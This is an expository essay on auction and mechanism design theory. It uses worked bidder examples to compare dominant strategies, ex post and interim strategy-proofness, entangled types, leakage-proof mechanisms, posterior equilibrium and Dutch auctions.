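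A clock auction removes the problem for a single painting. The price rises in fixed steps, and bidders can only stay in or quit for good. Ann cannot make a jump bid, and with two bidders the auction ends as soon as one quits, so Ben's only choice is the price at which to quit. According to the same notes, staying in until the price reaches one's value is dominant up to the size of the step.

The problem also arises when two clock auctions run at the same time. Suppose Ann values each of two paintings at $200 and Ben values each at $100. Ben plans to stay in both auctions until the end, unless Ann quits the first one immediately, in which case he will quit the second. Ann wins neither painting if she stays in both auctions up to $200, but she gets the second for almost nothing if she quits the first immediately.

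Deleting unused moves, which helped with "reverse", would also remove the opening bid of 0.9, since nobody who raises in small steps ever makes it. But in a game with several stages, an ex post equilibrium can fail to be dominant even when no unused moves are left. Suppose Ann and Ben are in a second-price auction for a painting, and Ben hears Ann's bid before he makes his own. Truthful bidding is an ex post equilibrium, and each possible bid is truthful for some type. Yet truthful bidding is not dominant for Ann. Suppose she values the painting at $70, and Ben plans to bid $100 if she bids $50 or more and nothing if she bids less. She gets nothing by bidding $70, but she gets the painting for free by bidding $49.

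No truthful type of Ben would follow this plan, because it has him bid as if his value were $100 after one announcement and zero after another. Nisan's result would still apply if the seller could restrict Ben to plans of the form "bid v, whatever Ann has bid". But an auction's rules specify which moves are allowed at each point, so a seller who allows Ben to bid $100 and to bid nothing can't stop him from choosing between them based on what he has heard. The seller can prevent this only by hiding Ann's bid from him, which turns the auction back into a sealed-bid one.

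### From a strategy-proof rule to a multi-stage protocol

Sellers may still have reasons to run an auction in stages, such as privacy. *Private From Whom?* (Gao and Tang, 2026) points out that the auctioneer learns every bidder's value in a sealed-bid second-price auction but never learns the winner's value in an ascending auction. The bidders learn the same things in both. The paper studies protocols in which an auctioneer questions bidders one at a time, and Proposition 8 covers what happens to incentives when such a protocol replaces a direct mechanism.

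A protocol is "pruned" if every point in the game is reached for some combination of types when everybody follows the prescribed strategies. If a pruned protocol carries out a strategy-proof rule, then following those strategies is an ex post equilibrium.

To see why, suppose that Ann departs from her strategy while Ben follows his, and that play ends at some point z. Since the protocol is pruned, some combination of types leads to z when both follow their strategies. Let θ_A' be Ann's type in that combination. Ben, with his actual type, made all of his moves on the way to z, so play would also have ended at z if Ann had followed the strategy for type θ_A' against him. Her departure therefore gave her what she would have got by reporting θ_A' in the direct mechanism. Since the rule is strategy-proof, this can't be better for her than reporting her true type.

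Without pruning, the conclusion can fail. Brown University's notes on ascending auctions describe an auction with an extra rule: if a certain bidder stays silent at one price and then bids at the next, the auction ends and she wins at the earlier price. When everyone bids sincerely, the rule never applies and the result is the same as in an ordinary ascending auction. But the favoured bidder can stay silent at the opening price of zero, bid at the next price and win the painting for nothing. Pruning removes this option because no sincere bidder stays silent at a low price and then bids at a higher one.

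The proof assumes that Ben follows his strategy, so it can't establish dominance. Dominance can in fact be lost, as in the auction where Ann announces her bid first. Gao and Tang add that the move to a protocol can also destroy Bayesian incentive compatibility, because a bidder may learn something about her rivals before she acts.

How much losing dominance should matter to a seller is partly an empirical question. Hagiwara cites an experiment by Kagel, Harstad and Levin (1987) in which subjects were much more likely to bid truthfully in an ascending auction than in a sealed-bid second-price auction. In *As-If Dominant Strategy Mechanisms*, Nagel and Saitto (2025) describe a trade-off in which a dominant strategy often requires the designer to hide earlier moves from participants, but revealing those moves may make their behaviour more predictable. They propose a condition between dominance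 and ex post equilibrium. Each participant must have a strategy that would be dominant if the others had to behave as though everyone were moving at once, and every combination of such strategies must be an ex post equilibrium. When Ann announces her bid first, bidding her true value of $70 is such a strategy, because it is her best bid against any bid of Ben's that doesn't depend on hers.

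## Interdependent values: truthful reporting that is optimal but not dominant

Ben's lies can cost Ann money when values are private, but they can give her a reason to lie only when values are interdependent. The earlier auction with β = 1/2 is an example. The painting is worth θ_A + θ_B/2 to Ann, and the winner pays 1.5 times the loser's report.

Suppose Ann's type is 0.3 and Ben's is 0.9, but Ben reports 0.4. If Ann reports truthfully, she loses and gets nothing. If she reports 0.5, she wins and pays 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6. The painting is worth 0.3 + 0.45 = 0.75 to her, so she gains 0.15.

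If the other bidder instead exaggerates his type, a truthful winner can overpay. Suppose Ann's type is 0.7 and Ben's is 0.1, but Ben reports 0.6. If Ann reports truthfully, she wins and pays 0.9 for a painting that is worth only 0.7 + 0.05 = 0.75 to her. She loses 0.15, which she could have avoided by reporting any type below 0.6.

The proof for private values fails here because Ben's lie changes the price without changing what the painting is worth. If Ben's type were 0.4, the painting would be worth 0.5 to Ann and the price would be 0.6, so she would be right to refuse. If his type is 0.9 but he reports 0.4, the price is still 0.6 but the painting is worth 0.75 to her. The ex-post inequality applies only when Ben reports his true type.

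Ann's payoff from winning against a report r_B is

θ_A + βθ_B − (1 + β)r_B = (θ_A − r_B) + β(θ_B − r_B).

The first term is positive exactly when a truthful report wins. The second term is zero if Ben is honest or if β is zero. Otherwise it moves Ann's best report from θ_A to θ_A + β(θ_B − r_B), which is 0.55 in the first example and 0.45 in the second. By telling the truth, Ann loses or forgoes at most β times the size of Ben's lie, so if his report is off by 0.02, she loses or forgoes at most 0.01.

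Bergemann and Morris derive the same best report for the shared garden. Suppose one neighbour's type is 0.8 and the other's is 0.6, but the other reports 0.2. The first neighbour then does best to report 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 1.0. The planner calculates that a unit of garden is worth 1.0 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 1.1 to her, which is correct because her misreport offsets her neighbour's. Truthful reporting is therefore not dominant in the garden mechanism for any β above zero.

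Telling everyone to bid their true value in an ordinary second-price auction doesn't help. As Perry and Reny point out in *An Ex-Post Efficient Auction*, bidders with interdependent values don't know their own values, so they can't follow this advice.

### Two ways to extend dominance

With private values, requiring a dominant strategy to be best at the actual types is equivalent to requiring it to be best on average, but with interdependent values the two requirements differ. Feng and Wu therefore distinguish two extensions of strategy-proofness. Ex post strategy-proofness requires truthful reporting to be best for every combination of the others' true types and reports. Interim strategy-proofness requires it to give each participant the highest expected payoff, averaged over the others' types, whatever strategies the others use.

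The conditions differ in what Ann has to know about Ben before she can be sure that truth is her best report.

| Condition | Must Ann have the right beliefs about Ben's type? | Must she expect Ben to be truthful? |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian incentive compatible | Yes | Yes |
| Interim strategy-proof | Yes | No |
| Ex-post incentive compatible | No | Yes |
| Ex post strategy-proof | No | No |

An ex-post strategy-proof mechanism meets all four conditions, and a mechanism that meets any of them is Bayesian incentive compatible. But neither ex-post incentive compatibility nor interim strategy-proofness implies the other.

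The auction with β = 1/2 is ex-post incentive compatible but not interim strategy-proof. Suppose Ben's type is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and he reports 0.6 if it is below 0.5 and 1 otherwise. If Ann's type is 0.7 and she reports it, she wins only when Ben's type is below 0.5. Ben's type then averages 0.25, so the painting is worth 0.825 to her on average, but she pays 0.9. She would do better to report less than 0.6 and never win.

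In *Interim Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, Feng and Wu (2023) use a strategy of this kind to show that bidding in an ordinary second-price auction is no longer simple. They then give a mechanism in which truthful reporting is optimal against every such strategy. The painting is worth θ_A + β(θ_B − 1/2) to Ann. Types are independent and uniformly distributed on [0, 1], so given her own type, its expected value to her is θ_A. If the two reports are r_A and r_B, she gets the painting with probability 1/2 + (r_A − r_B)/2 and pays r_A²/4 whether she gets it or not. The same rules apply to Ben.

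Suppose Ann's type is 0.6. If she reports 0.8 instead, her chance of getting the painting rises by 0.1, which is worth 0.06 to her on average. Her payment rises from 0.09 to 0.16, so the lie costs her 0.01. If she reports 0.4, she gives up 0.06 in value and saves only 0.05 in payment.

This calculation works for every strategy of Ben's because adding 0.2 to her report raises her chance of winning by the same amount whatever he reports. In a second-price auction, raising her report matters only if Ben's report lies between her old and new reports, and Ben can choose a strategy that puts it there only when the painting is worth little. Feng and Wu prove that, under some regularity conditions, an auction can be interim strategy-proof only if each bidder's chance of winning is a function of their own report minus a function of the others' reports. The chance must also rise with the bidder's own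 report, and it determines the payment.

The mechanism is not ex-post incentive compatible. Suppose β = 1/2, Ann's type is 0.6, and she knows that Ben's type is 1 and that he reports it truthfully. The painting is then worth 0.85 to her. She gets a payoff of about 0.181 if she reports 0.85, but only 0.165 if she reports her true type.

It is also inefficient. If the types are 0.8 and 0.6 and both bidders report them, the bidder with the lower type gets the painting 40% of the time. Giving the painting to whoever values it most is incompatible with the subtraction rule, since a small change in Ann's report then changes the winner for some of Ben's reports but not others. Feng and Wu cite a 1988 paper by Williams and Radner showing that no interim strategy-proof mechanism can be efficient if types form a continuous interval and values are at all interdependent.

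### Valuation intervals and entangled types

Computer scientists who design auctions for interdependent values often treat ex-post incentive compatibility as the strongest condition they can ask for. *Interdependent Values without Single-Crossing* (2018) explains that one bidder's misreport could make the auctioneer overcharge another, and *Constant Approximation for Private Interdependent Valuations* (2023) calls the point well known. Feng and Wu show that whether the point holds depends on how finely types are divided.

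In Feng and Wu's leading example, Ann and Ben each have a type from 0, 1/K, 2/K, ..., 1, where K is a whole number. The painting is again worth θ_i + βθ_j to bidder i, with β between 0 and 1. Ann knows her own type but not Ben's, so she knows only that the painting is worth between θ_A and θ_A + β to her. They call this range the valuation interval of her type.

Now fix a report by Ben, and take two neighbouring types of Ann's, a and a − 1/K. Suppose that Ann would win by reporting a and lose by reporting a − 1/K, and let p be the extra amount she pays if she wins. Ex post strategy-proofness puts two limits on p:

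- If Ann's type is a, she must be willing to win whatever Ben's true type is. The hardest case is a type of 0, when the painting is worth only a to her. So p can't be more than a.
- If Ann's type is a − 1/K, she must be willing to lose whatever Ben's true type is. The hardest case is a type of 1, when the painting is worth a − 1/K + β to her. So p can't be less than that.

Both limits can hold only if a − 1/K + β ≤ a, which means βK ≤ 1. The same argument works if the higher report only raises Ann's chance of winning. If βK > 1, no price lets the seller treat the two types differently.

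For K = 4, the types are 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The table shows Ann's valuation intervals for two values of β.

| Ann's type | β = 1/4 | β = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 0.25 | 0 to 0.5 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.25 to 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.5 to 1 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 to 1 | 0.75 to 1.25 |
| 1 | 1 to 1.25 | 1 to 1.5 |

When β is 1/4, βK is exactly 1 and neighbouring intervals only touch, so the painting can go to the bidder with the higher report. Suppose ties go to Ann. If Ben reports 0.5, Ann wins with any report of 0.5 or more, and she must pay 0.5. The price can't be higher, because the painting may be worth only 0.5 to Ann if her type is 0.5. It can't be lower, because the painting may be worth as much as 0.5 to her if her type is 0.25. By the same reasoning, Ben has to pay Ann's report plus 0.25 when he wins.

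Ann will now never regret reporting truthfully, even if Ben lies. If his type is 0 but he reports 0.5, Ann, with type 0.5, pays 0.5 for a painting worth 0.5 to her. At the earlier price of 1 + β times the loser's report, she would have paid 0.625 and lost 0.125. Ex-post incentive compatibility allows the seller a wider range of prices. When Ben reports 0.5, the price can be anything from 0.375 to 0.625, because those are the painting's values to Ann at types 0.25 and 0.5 if Ben is honest.

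When β is 1/2, βK is 2 and the intervals of neighbouring types overlap. If Ben reports 0.5 and Ann's type 0.5 is to win while her type 0.25 loses, the price must be at most 0.5 and at least 0.75, which is impossible. So the seller must give these two types the same chance of winning. The intervals of types 0 and 0.5 share only the point 0.5, but these types must also get the same chance, because each must get the same chance as type 0.25.

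Feng and Wu call two types entangled if a chain of overlapping types connects them. With β = 1/2, all five types are entangled, and Ann's report can't affect her chance of getting the painting. The seller could still decide whether she gets it by tossing a coin or using Ben's report.

The general result covers single-object auctions with finitely many types of any kind, provided each bidder's value always depends to some extent on the others' types. An allocation rule can be part of an ex post strategy-proof mechanism if and only if it gives entangled types the same chance of winning and never gives a higher type a smaller chance than a lower one. One type is higher than another if the two aren't entangled and its interval lies wholly above the other's, apart perhaps from a shared endpoint.

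In the leading example, β can be at most 1/K, which is a tight limit when K is large. If types run from $0 to $1,000 in one-dollar steps, K is 1,000 and β can't exceed 0.001. If types form a continuum, any fixed amount of interdependence entangles all of them. The computer scientists' view is then correct, except for mechanisms in which a bidder's own report doesn't affect whether they win.

The two ex post conditions differ most when people want the same thing. Suppose each of three jurors has seen a clue that points to guilt or innocence, and all three want to convict exactly when most of the clues point to guilt. The court follows the majority of their reported clues. This rule is ex-post incentive compatible because a juror who expects the others to report honestly wants the court to have her clue too. Bergemann and Morris note that efficient rules always satisfy this condition when interests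 coincide.

But suppose the first juror has seen a clue to guilt, the other two have seen clues to innocence, and the second juror lies. If the first juror is honest, the court convicts by two reports to one, although two of the three clues point to innocence. If she also lies, the court acquits, which is what she wants. No payments to the jurors can make honesty a dominant strategy here. Feng and Wu show that if the others' information could reverse each participant's preference between any two outcomes, the only ex post strategy-proof rules are those that always choose the same outcome.

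### Single-crossing and strong single-crossing

For the seller who wants the painting to go to whoever values it most, ex-post incentive compatibility is much easier to achieve. It requires single-crossing, which means that if Ann values the painting most, a rise in her own type, with the others' types fixed, must not change that. In the θ_i + βθ_j auction, this again means β can't be more than 1, so the condition holds in both columns of the table above.

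*Efficient Auctions* (Dasgupta and Maskin, 2000) generalises the second-price auction to such cases when a single number can represent each buyer's information. For a single object, the seller finds the lowest type at which the winner would still value it most, given the other buyers' reports, and charges the winner's value at that type. The buyers' value functions can differ. Suppose the painting is worth θ_A + θ_B/2 to Ann and θ_B + θ_A/4 to Ben, and Ben reports 0.6. Both values equal 0.7 when Ann's type is 0.4, so Ann wins with any report above 0.4 and pays 0.7. If her type is 0.5 and both report truthfully, she wins although Ben's report is higher, because the painting is worth 0.8 to her and 0.725 to him.

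Assuming that no two bidders ever value the object equally, Feng and Wu prove that an efficient auction can be ex post strategy-proof if and only if strong single-crossing holds. This condition requires that if Ann values the painting most at one type, she also values it most at every higher type and at every type entangled with the first, even a lower one. When K = 4, β = 1/2 and Ben's type is 0.5, Ann values the painting more than Ben does if her type is 0.75 but not if it is 0.25. Those two types are entangled, so the condition fails.

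Entangled types don't always rule out efficiency. Suppose β is 1/4, Ann's type is 0, 0.1 or 0.6, and Ben's is 0.3 or 0.9. Ann's two low types are entangled, because the painting is worth between 0.075 and 0.225 to her at type 0 and between 0.175 and 0.325 at type 0.1. But at both of these types, Ben values the painting more than she does, whatever his own type, so an efficient seller doesn't need to tell them apart. Ann should win only if her type is 0.6 and Ben's is 0.3.

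Feng and Wu's pricing rule charges the winner the highest value she could have put on the painting while still losing, given the others' reports. Here Ann pays 0.325 if she wins. A price as high as 0.675 would also work, because the painting is worth at least that much to her at type 0.6. If Ben's type could also be 0.05, the seller would have to give Ann the painting at type 0.1 and refuse it to her at type 0, and no price would work.

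### Whether to expect a truthful rival

In most auctions with interdependent values, the seller has to settle for a mechanism in which truth is Ann's best report only if Ben is truthful too. People do not always report truthfully, even in simpler settings. *Designing Simple Mechanisms* (2024) describes an experiment in which Rees-Jones and Skowronek asked medical students who had recently gone through the US residency match to use the same algorithm again, with money at stake. 23% of them submitted untruthful rankings. In strategy-proof systems that assign students to degree programmes, some applicants rank a place without a scholarship above the same place with one, although the scholarship is worth thousands of euros.

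Oil companies have more practice at bidding than medical students have at ranking hospitals, so the 23% may not carry over. But participants in those systems could ignore each other's mistakes, whereas in the auction with β = 1/2, Ann's best report depends on how far Ben's report is from the truth.

Even a rational Ben may not be truthful, because the auction has other ex post equilibria. *Efficient and Dominance Solvable Auctions with Interdependent Valuations* (Chung and Ely, 2019) constructs a family of them for the ordinary second-price auction. When β is 1/2, the efficient equilibrium of that auction is for each bidder to bid 1.5 times his or her type. Suppose each bidder does this unless his or her type lies between 0.4 and 0.6. In that range, Ann bids 0.6 + θ_A/2, which is at least 0.8, and Ben bids 0.4 + θ_B/2, which is at most 0.7.

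Ann then wins whenever both types are in the range. She pays 0.4 + θ_B/2 for a painting worth θ_A + θ_B/2 to her, so she never regrets winning. Ben would have to pay 0.6 + θ_A/2 for a painting worth θ_B + θ_A/2 to him, so he never regrets losing. But if Ann's type is 0.45 and Ben's is 0.55, the painting goes to the bidder who values it less. With private values, every inefficient equilibrium of the second-price auction involves a dominated strategy, one that never does better than some other strategy and sometimes does worse. Chung and Ely show that the equilibrium here involves no dominated strategy if the range is narrow enough.

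Their partial answer is to remove dominated strategies repeatedly. In the direct auction with β = 1/2, suppose Ann's type is 0.6, so the painting is worth between 0.6 and 1.1 to her. If Ben reports less than 0.4, she would pay less than 0.6 and is sure to gain by winning, so any report of hers below 0.4 is dominated by a report of 0.4. If Ben reports more than 0.73, she would pay more than 1.1 and is sure to lose by winning, so her reports above 0.73 are dominated too.

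The same reasoning limits what Ben can report at each of his types, so Ann can infer something about his type from his report. For example, if Ben reports 0.45, his type must be at least 0.175. The painting is then worth at least 0.6875 to Ann, and she pays 0.675 if she wins, so she is sure to gain. Her lowest surviving report rises from 0.40 to 0.47 in the second round. Her possible reports run from 0.53 to 0.64 after the third round and from 0.57 to 0.64 after the fourth, and they converge to 0.6 as the rounds continue.

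Chung and Ely prove that with two bidders, single-crossing is enough for this process to leave only the efficient equilibrium. Ann must assume that Ben avoids dominated reports, that he expects her to avoid them, and so on for as many rounds as the process takes. She no longer needs to assume that he is truthful or have beliefs about how likely his types are. This reasoning fails at the first step if a bidder makes the kind of mistake that the medical students made.

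The condition becomes stricter with more bidders. If there are n bidders and each one's value is the bidder's own type plus β times the sum of the others' types, truthful reporting is an ex post equilibrium for β up to 1, but the elimination works only if β is below 1/(n − 1). In Bergemann and Morris' formula, a bidder's best report differs from the truth by β times the sum of the rivals' misreports, so if each of the n − 1 rivals is off by at most d, the bidder should be off by at most β(n − 1)d. The range of possible misreports therefore shrinks from round to round only if β(n − 1) is less than 1. With three bidders and β = 1/2, it stops shrinking, and the process never rules out any report from 0.3 to 0.8 for a bidder of type 0.6.

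Chung and Ely have to remove reports that are only weakly dominated, which do worse than another report in some cases and equally well in the rest. In the auction, many false reports give the same result as the truth, so removing only reports that always do worse would achieve little. Bergemann and Morris avoid this by changing the auction so that, with a small probability ε, the seller ignores who reported the most and gives each bidder the painting with a probability proportional to their report, sometimes keeping it. With suitable payments, every false report then lowers the bidder's expected payoff when the others are truthful, and their result about the garden holds for the auction too.

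If β is at least 1/(n − 1), Bergemann and Morris show that no mechanism can guarantee the intended result in this way, because bidders with different types may have identical preferences. Take three bidders and β = 1/2. A bidder of type 0.2 who is sure that both rivals have type 0.8 values the painting at 0.2 + 0.8 = 1. A bidder of type 0.8 who is sure that both rivals have type 0.2 also values it at 1. They would be willing to send the same messages in any mechanism, so the seller can't rely on telling them apart.

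## Pure strategies: why knowing the others' types covers knowing their actions

Ann may regret a planned bid because she learns Ben's type, or because she sees his bid before making her own. By definition, an ex post equilibrium rules out only the first kind of regret, and it assumes that nobody sees anyone else's message before choosing. Real markets often break that assumption. Häfner and colleagues mention traders who put their servers next to an exchange to see orders sooner than their rivals, and blockchain users who read pending transactions and get their own in first.

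If all strategies are pure, however, an ex post equilibrium also ensures that Ann won't regret her choice after learning Ben's action. If she knew his type and strategy, she could work out his action, so seeing it would add nothing. If she saw only the action, she would often know less, because several of his types may act alike.

### The proof for a single round

Suppose participant i sees that the others have sent the messages a. Since their strategies are pure, i can list every combination of types θ_-i that would have produced a. For each combination on the list, σ_-i(θ_-i) = a, and the inequality that defines an ex post equilibrium becomes

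U_i(σ_i(θ_i), a; θ) ≥ U_i(m_i, a; θ)

for every message m_i. The planned message σ_i(θ_i) is therefore a best reply to a at every combination on the list. After seeing a, i may think some combinations likelier than others, but as with strategy-proofness, a message that is best in every case is also best on average, whatever the probabilities. If i sees only some of the others' messages, the list gets longer, but the planned message is still optimal at every combination on it.

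In this example, two of Ben's types act alike. The painting is again worth θ_A + θ_B/2 to Ann and θ_B + θ_A/2 to Ben, now in dollars. Ann's type is 20 or 80, and Ben's is 10, 50 or 60. Each says "low" or "high". Ben gets the painting for $40 if he says "high" and Ann says "low". Otherwise Ann gets it, and she pays $20 if Ben says "low" and $70 if he says "high". Ann says "high" if her type is 80, and Ben says "high" if his type is 50 or 60.

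Ann's message makes a difference only when Ben says "high". The table shows what she gains in that case.

| Ann's type | Her message | Ben's type is 50 | Ben's type is 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | high (planned) | 35 | 40 |
| 80 | low | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | high | −25 | −20 |
| 20 | low (planned) | 0 | 0 |

If Ann overhears Ben say "high", she can't tell whether his type is 50 or 60, but she doesn't need to, because her planned message is better either way. Ben's planned message is also at least as good as the alternative, whatever Ann says. When she says "low", saying "high" gains him $20 or $30 at his two upper types and would lose him $20 at type 10. When she says "high", his message changes nothing for him.

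Now suppose Ann's price against "high" is $107 instead of $70. At type 80, the painting is worth $105 to her if Ben's type is 50 and $110 if it is 60. If the two are equally likely, she gains 50 cents on average by saying "high", so she still wants to say it after overhearing what Ben says. But she would regret it if she learned that his type was 50, because she would then prefer "low", so the strategies are no longer an ex post equilibrium.

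The proof needs at least one combination of types on the list. If Ben does something that none of his types would do, such as sending "reverse" in the earlier auction, the list is empty and Ann can't conclude anything from the ex post inequality. The proof also fails for mixed strategies, because a player in matching pennies who knows the opponent's type still doesn't know whether the opponent will play heads or tails.

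### Leakage-proofness

Häfner and colleagues make protection against regret about actions a formal requirement. In their model, the designer chooses a game with finitely many stages. Several players may act at once within a stage, and everyone sees what happened in earlier stages. The designer can't control who sees whose action within the current stage. A "leakage order" ranks the players, and each player sees the current actions of those ranked below but not of those with the same rank. Players may be unsure of the order or have private information about it, and the rules of the game can't depend on it.

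An equilibrium of the game without leaks is leakage-proof if, for every set of assumptions about possible leaks and what players know about them, the game with leaks also has an equilibrium in which the players ignore the leaks and act as before at every point they can reach by following their strategies. The definition applies to pruned games, in which every point is reachable for some combination of types.

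Any equilibrium in dominant strategies is leakage-proof, since a dominant strategy is best against whatever action a player sees. Truthful bidding in a second-price auction is one example. The first-price auction is not leakage-proof, because a bidder who sees a rival's bid of $20 will bid $21.

The paper's main theorem shows that a designer who worries about leaks needs this property. Suppose the designer wants each type of each player to have a particular expected payoff, no matter who is listening. A game can achieve this only if, after pruning, it has a leakage-proof equilibrium with those payoffs. Suppose instead that Ann could gain by acting on a leak, and that she alone sees the others' actions, while they hardly suspect it and play as usual. She would get the intended payoff if she ignored what she saw, so she gets more by using it. Her payoff then depends on whether she is listening,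 which the designer wanted to avoid.

This theorem depends on players possibly not knowing who can see whose moves. Häfner and colleagues construct a two-player game that gives the right outcome under every leakage order, provided that everyone knows the order. Without leaks, both players report at the same time. If everyone knows that player 1 can see player 2's moves, they switch to having player 1 report first, when there is no report to see. But if player 2 doesn't know about the leak, the players can't make this switch, so player 1 sees player 2's report and sometimes gains by lying.

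Very large games may not need such precautions. Kalai (2004), in *Large Robust Games*, studied simultaneous-move games with many players, where each player's payoff depends roughly on what the others do as a group, not on which individual does what. The equilibria of these games still hold when some players move later and see part of what the others have done, and when players can revise their choices. The result does not apply to an auction with only two or three bidders.

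### Games with several stages

In a game with several stages, a leak could also help Ann plan her later moves. The proof extends to this case with an extra step.

Suppose that pure strategies form an ex post equilibrium of a pruned game. Suppose also that Ann has followed her strategy up to some point, sees what the others are doing at the current stage, and finds a plan that would earn her more on average than carrying on. Then the plan must earn her more at some combination of the others' types that is consistent with everything she has seen. Because the others' strategies are pure, these types and the public history of the game determine every move they make, including the ones that leaked to her. Ann could therefore make the same moves against these types without any leak, by working out the others' moves instead of seeing them. So the game without leaks has a strategy that follows her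 original one up to this point, then switches to the plan and earns her more at these types. An ex post equilibrium rules out such a strategy, so the profitable plan can't exist.

Pruning ensures that every move Ann can make is one that one of her types would make, so the others see nothing odd and continue to follow their strategies.

An ascending clock auction with three bidders shows what the argument covers. Cleo joins Ann and Ben, and the painting is worth to each bidder their own type plus half the sum of the other two types. Each bidder stays until the price reaches what the painting would be worth to them if everybody still in the auction had their type. While all three are in, a bidder of type θ therefore quits at 2θ. If somebody quits at price q, the others infer that this bidder's type is q/2, and a remaining bidder of type θ quits at 1.5θ + q/4.

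Suppose Ann's type is 0.8, Ben's is 0.6 and Cleo's is 0.4. Cleo quits at 0.8 and Ben at 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.1. Ann wins and pays 1.1 for a painting worth 1.3 to her. In general, the winner gains their own type minus the highest rival type, so nobody regrets their choices after learning the types.

Suppose Ben learns at 1.1 that Ann is about to stay in. This doesn't help him, because she won't quit before 1.4 and the painting is worth only 1.2 to him. Learning that Ben is about to quit doesn't help Ann either, because she was going to stay in anyway. A plan to stay past 1.1 only if she saw him quit would amount, against these types, to a plan to stay past 1.1.

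These strategies are not dominant. If Cleo quits at once for no good reason, the others will underestimate her type and may give up too early. Leakage-proofness doesn't require players to do well against such mistakes.

### Posterior equilibrium

Economists had already studied regret about actions in games with one round of messages. In *Posterior Implementability in a Two-Person Decision Problem*, Green and Laffont (1987) described two partners considering a joint venture, each with private information that matters to both. The partners exchange non-binding messages, then decide whether to sign. Each hears the other's message before anything is final, so either may want to take back their own. Green and Laffont asked which decisions the partners can reach without either wanting to do so.

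Let v_1(θ_1, θ_2) be what the venture is worth to the first partner, and let g(m_1, m_2) be the probability that it goes ahead after messages m_1 and m_2. In a posterior equilibrium, at every combination of types and messages that can occur, m_1 maximises the expected value of

v_1(θ_1, θ_2) × g(m_1, m_2),

where the expectation is over θ_2, given θ_1 and the message m_2 that the first partner has now heard. The same must hold for the second partner.

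Suppose Ann and Ben are the partners. Their types are independent and equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, and the venture is worth to each partner his or her own type plus half the other's, minus 0.75. Each says yes or no, and the venture goes ahead if both say yes. It is a posterior equilibrium for each to say yes when his or her type is at least 0.4. If Ann hears Ben say yes, she infers that his type is 0.7 on average. The venture is then worth 0.4 + 0.35 − 0.75 = 0 to her if her type is 0.4, and more if it is higher. If he says no, her answer makes no difference. But this isn't an ex post equilibrium. If Ann's type is 0.5 and Ben's is 0.4, the venture loses her 0.05, and she would say no if she knew his type.

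The same example shows that the revelation principle fails for posterior equilibrium. In the corresponding direct mechanism, the partners report their exact types, and the venture goes ahead if both reports are at least 0.4. Truthful reports lead to the same decisions as before. Ann, at type 0.5, had no wish to change her answer when she heard only "yes" from Ben, but when she hears him report exactly 0.4, she wants to lower her own report.

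Green and Laffont describe this as a trade-off. A small set of messages reveals little, which makes it easier to keep both partners content but leaves less scope for matching the decision to their information. The trade-off is severe in Green and Laffont's setting, where the partners are almost never both exactly indifferent about the venture. Green and Laffont prove that the probability of going ahead can take essentially only two values, and that a staircase-shaped line separates the combinations of types that lead to each. Harasha (2024), in *Private Posterior Implementation in Collective Decision Problems*, credits Niemeyer with extending the analysis to any number of participants.

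Posterior equilibrium falls between the ex post and Bayesian conditions. Jehiel, Meyer-ter-Vehn and colleagues (2006), in *Posterior Implementation vs Ex-Post Implementation*, point out that where it falls depends on how much the mechanism discloses. The posterior condition is the same as the ex post one if the mechanism discloses everyone's type, and reduces to the Bayesian one if it discloses nothing.

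Their example is a second-price auction in which each bidder has two signals, p and c, all of them independent and equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The painting is worth p_A + c_A × c_B to Ann. A bid is a single number, so bidders with quite different signals bid the same amount. In equilibrium, a bidder with signals p and c bids the amount x that satisfies x = p + c × k(x), where k(x) is the average c among rivals who bid x. For bids up to 4/9, k(x) works out at two thirds of the square root of x. (The paper's own solution implies √(x/2), which would be right only if the bidders at x were spread evenly over their range of c.)

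Suppose Ann's signals are p = 0.2 and c = 0.5, so she bids about 0.41, and she sees that Ben has bid 0.36. Rivals who bid that amount have an average c of 0.4, so the painting is worth 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4 to her on average, and she is happy to win it for 0.36. But Ben might have p = 0.36 and c = 0. The painting would then be worth only 0.2 to her, and if she knew that, she would want to lose. So the equilibrium is posterior but not ex post. Jehiel and colleagues add that if the painting must go to one of the two bidders, no non-trivial rule for choosing the winner is ex-post incentive compatible here.

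A one-round game with private values does not have this gap, because Ben's type matters to Ann only through his action. The November 2025 version of the paper by Häfner and colleagues contains the broader claim that every single-stage leakage-proof mechanism is ex-post incentive compatible. This holds for private values but not in general. The auction with the $107 price has one stage and is leakage-proof, yet Ann would change her message if she learned Ben's type.

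### The Dutch auction

For games with several stages, Häfner and colleagues define a sequential version of posterior equilibrium. At each point play can reach, a player who sees all the others' past and current actions must still want to continue as planned. They prove that, in a pruned game, an equilibrium has this property exactly when it is leakage-proof.

For one half of the proof, suppose everybody knows that Ann sees everything. A leakage-proof equilibrium must remain an equilibrium in this case, so her planned moves must be best even when she sees all the others' actions. For the other half, suppose Ann sees only some of the current actions. Any plan she could base on them would also be available to her if she saw them all, and none of those plans would then do better than her planned moves. Averaging over the actions she doesn't see shows that her planned moves are still best when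 she sees only some of them.

The sequential condition leaves out the others' future actions, so a leakage-proof mechanism with several stages can fail to be ex-post incentive compatible even when values are private. In a Dutch auction, the price starts high and falls until somebody accepts it. Suppose Ann and Ben each value a painting at $40 or $80, independently and with equal probability. The seller offers it to Ann for $50. If she refuses, he offers it to Ben for $45. If Ben also refuses, the seller offers it to Ann for $30.

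In equilibrium, a bidder with a value of $80 accepts their first offer. If Ann's value is $40, she waits for the $30 offer, and if Ben's is $40, he refuses. If Ann's value is $80, accepting at once gains her $30. Waiting gains her $50 if Ben's value is $40 and nothing if it is $80, an average of $25. Ben gets an offer only after Ann has refused $50, so he knows that she will accept $30 if he refuses. If his value is $80, he does best to accept and gain $35.

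Only one bidder acts at a time, so there is no simultaneous action to leak, and the equilibrium is leakage-proof. But if Ann's value is $80 and she learns that Ben's is $40, she will wait and gain $50 instead of $30. She can work out what Ben will do from his type, whereas an eavesdropper could only report what he has already done, and he has not yet acted.

The Dutch auction that Häfner and colleagues design works the same way with any number of bidders and values. Each stage offers the painting to one bidder at one price, and each type has one offer it is supposed to accept. Bidders can only choose which offer to accept first, so they are in effect choosing which type to imitate. The strategies are therefore optimal whenever reporting truthfully is best on average in the direct mechanism with the same outcomes and average payments.

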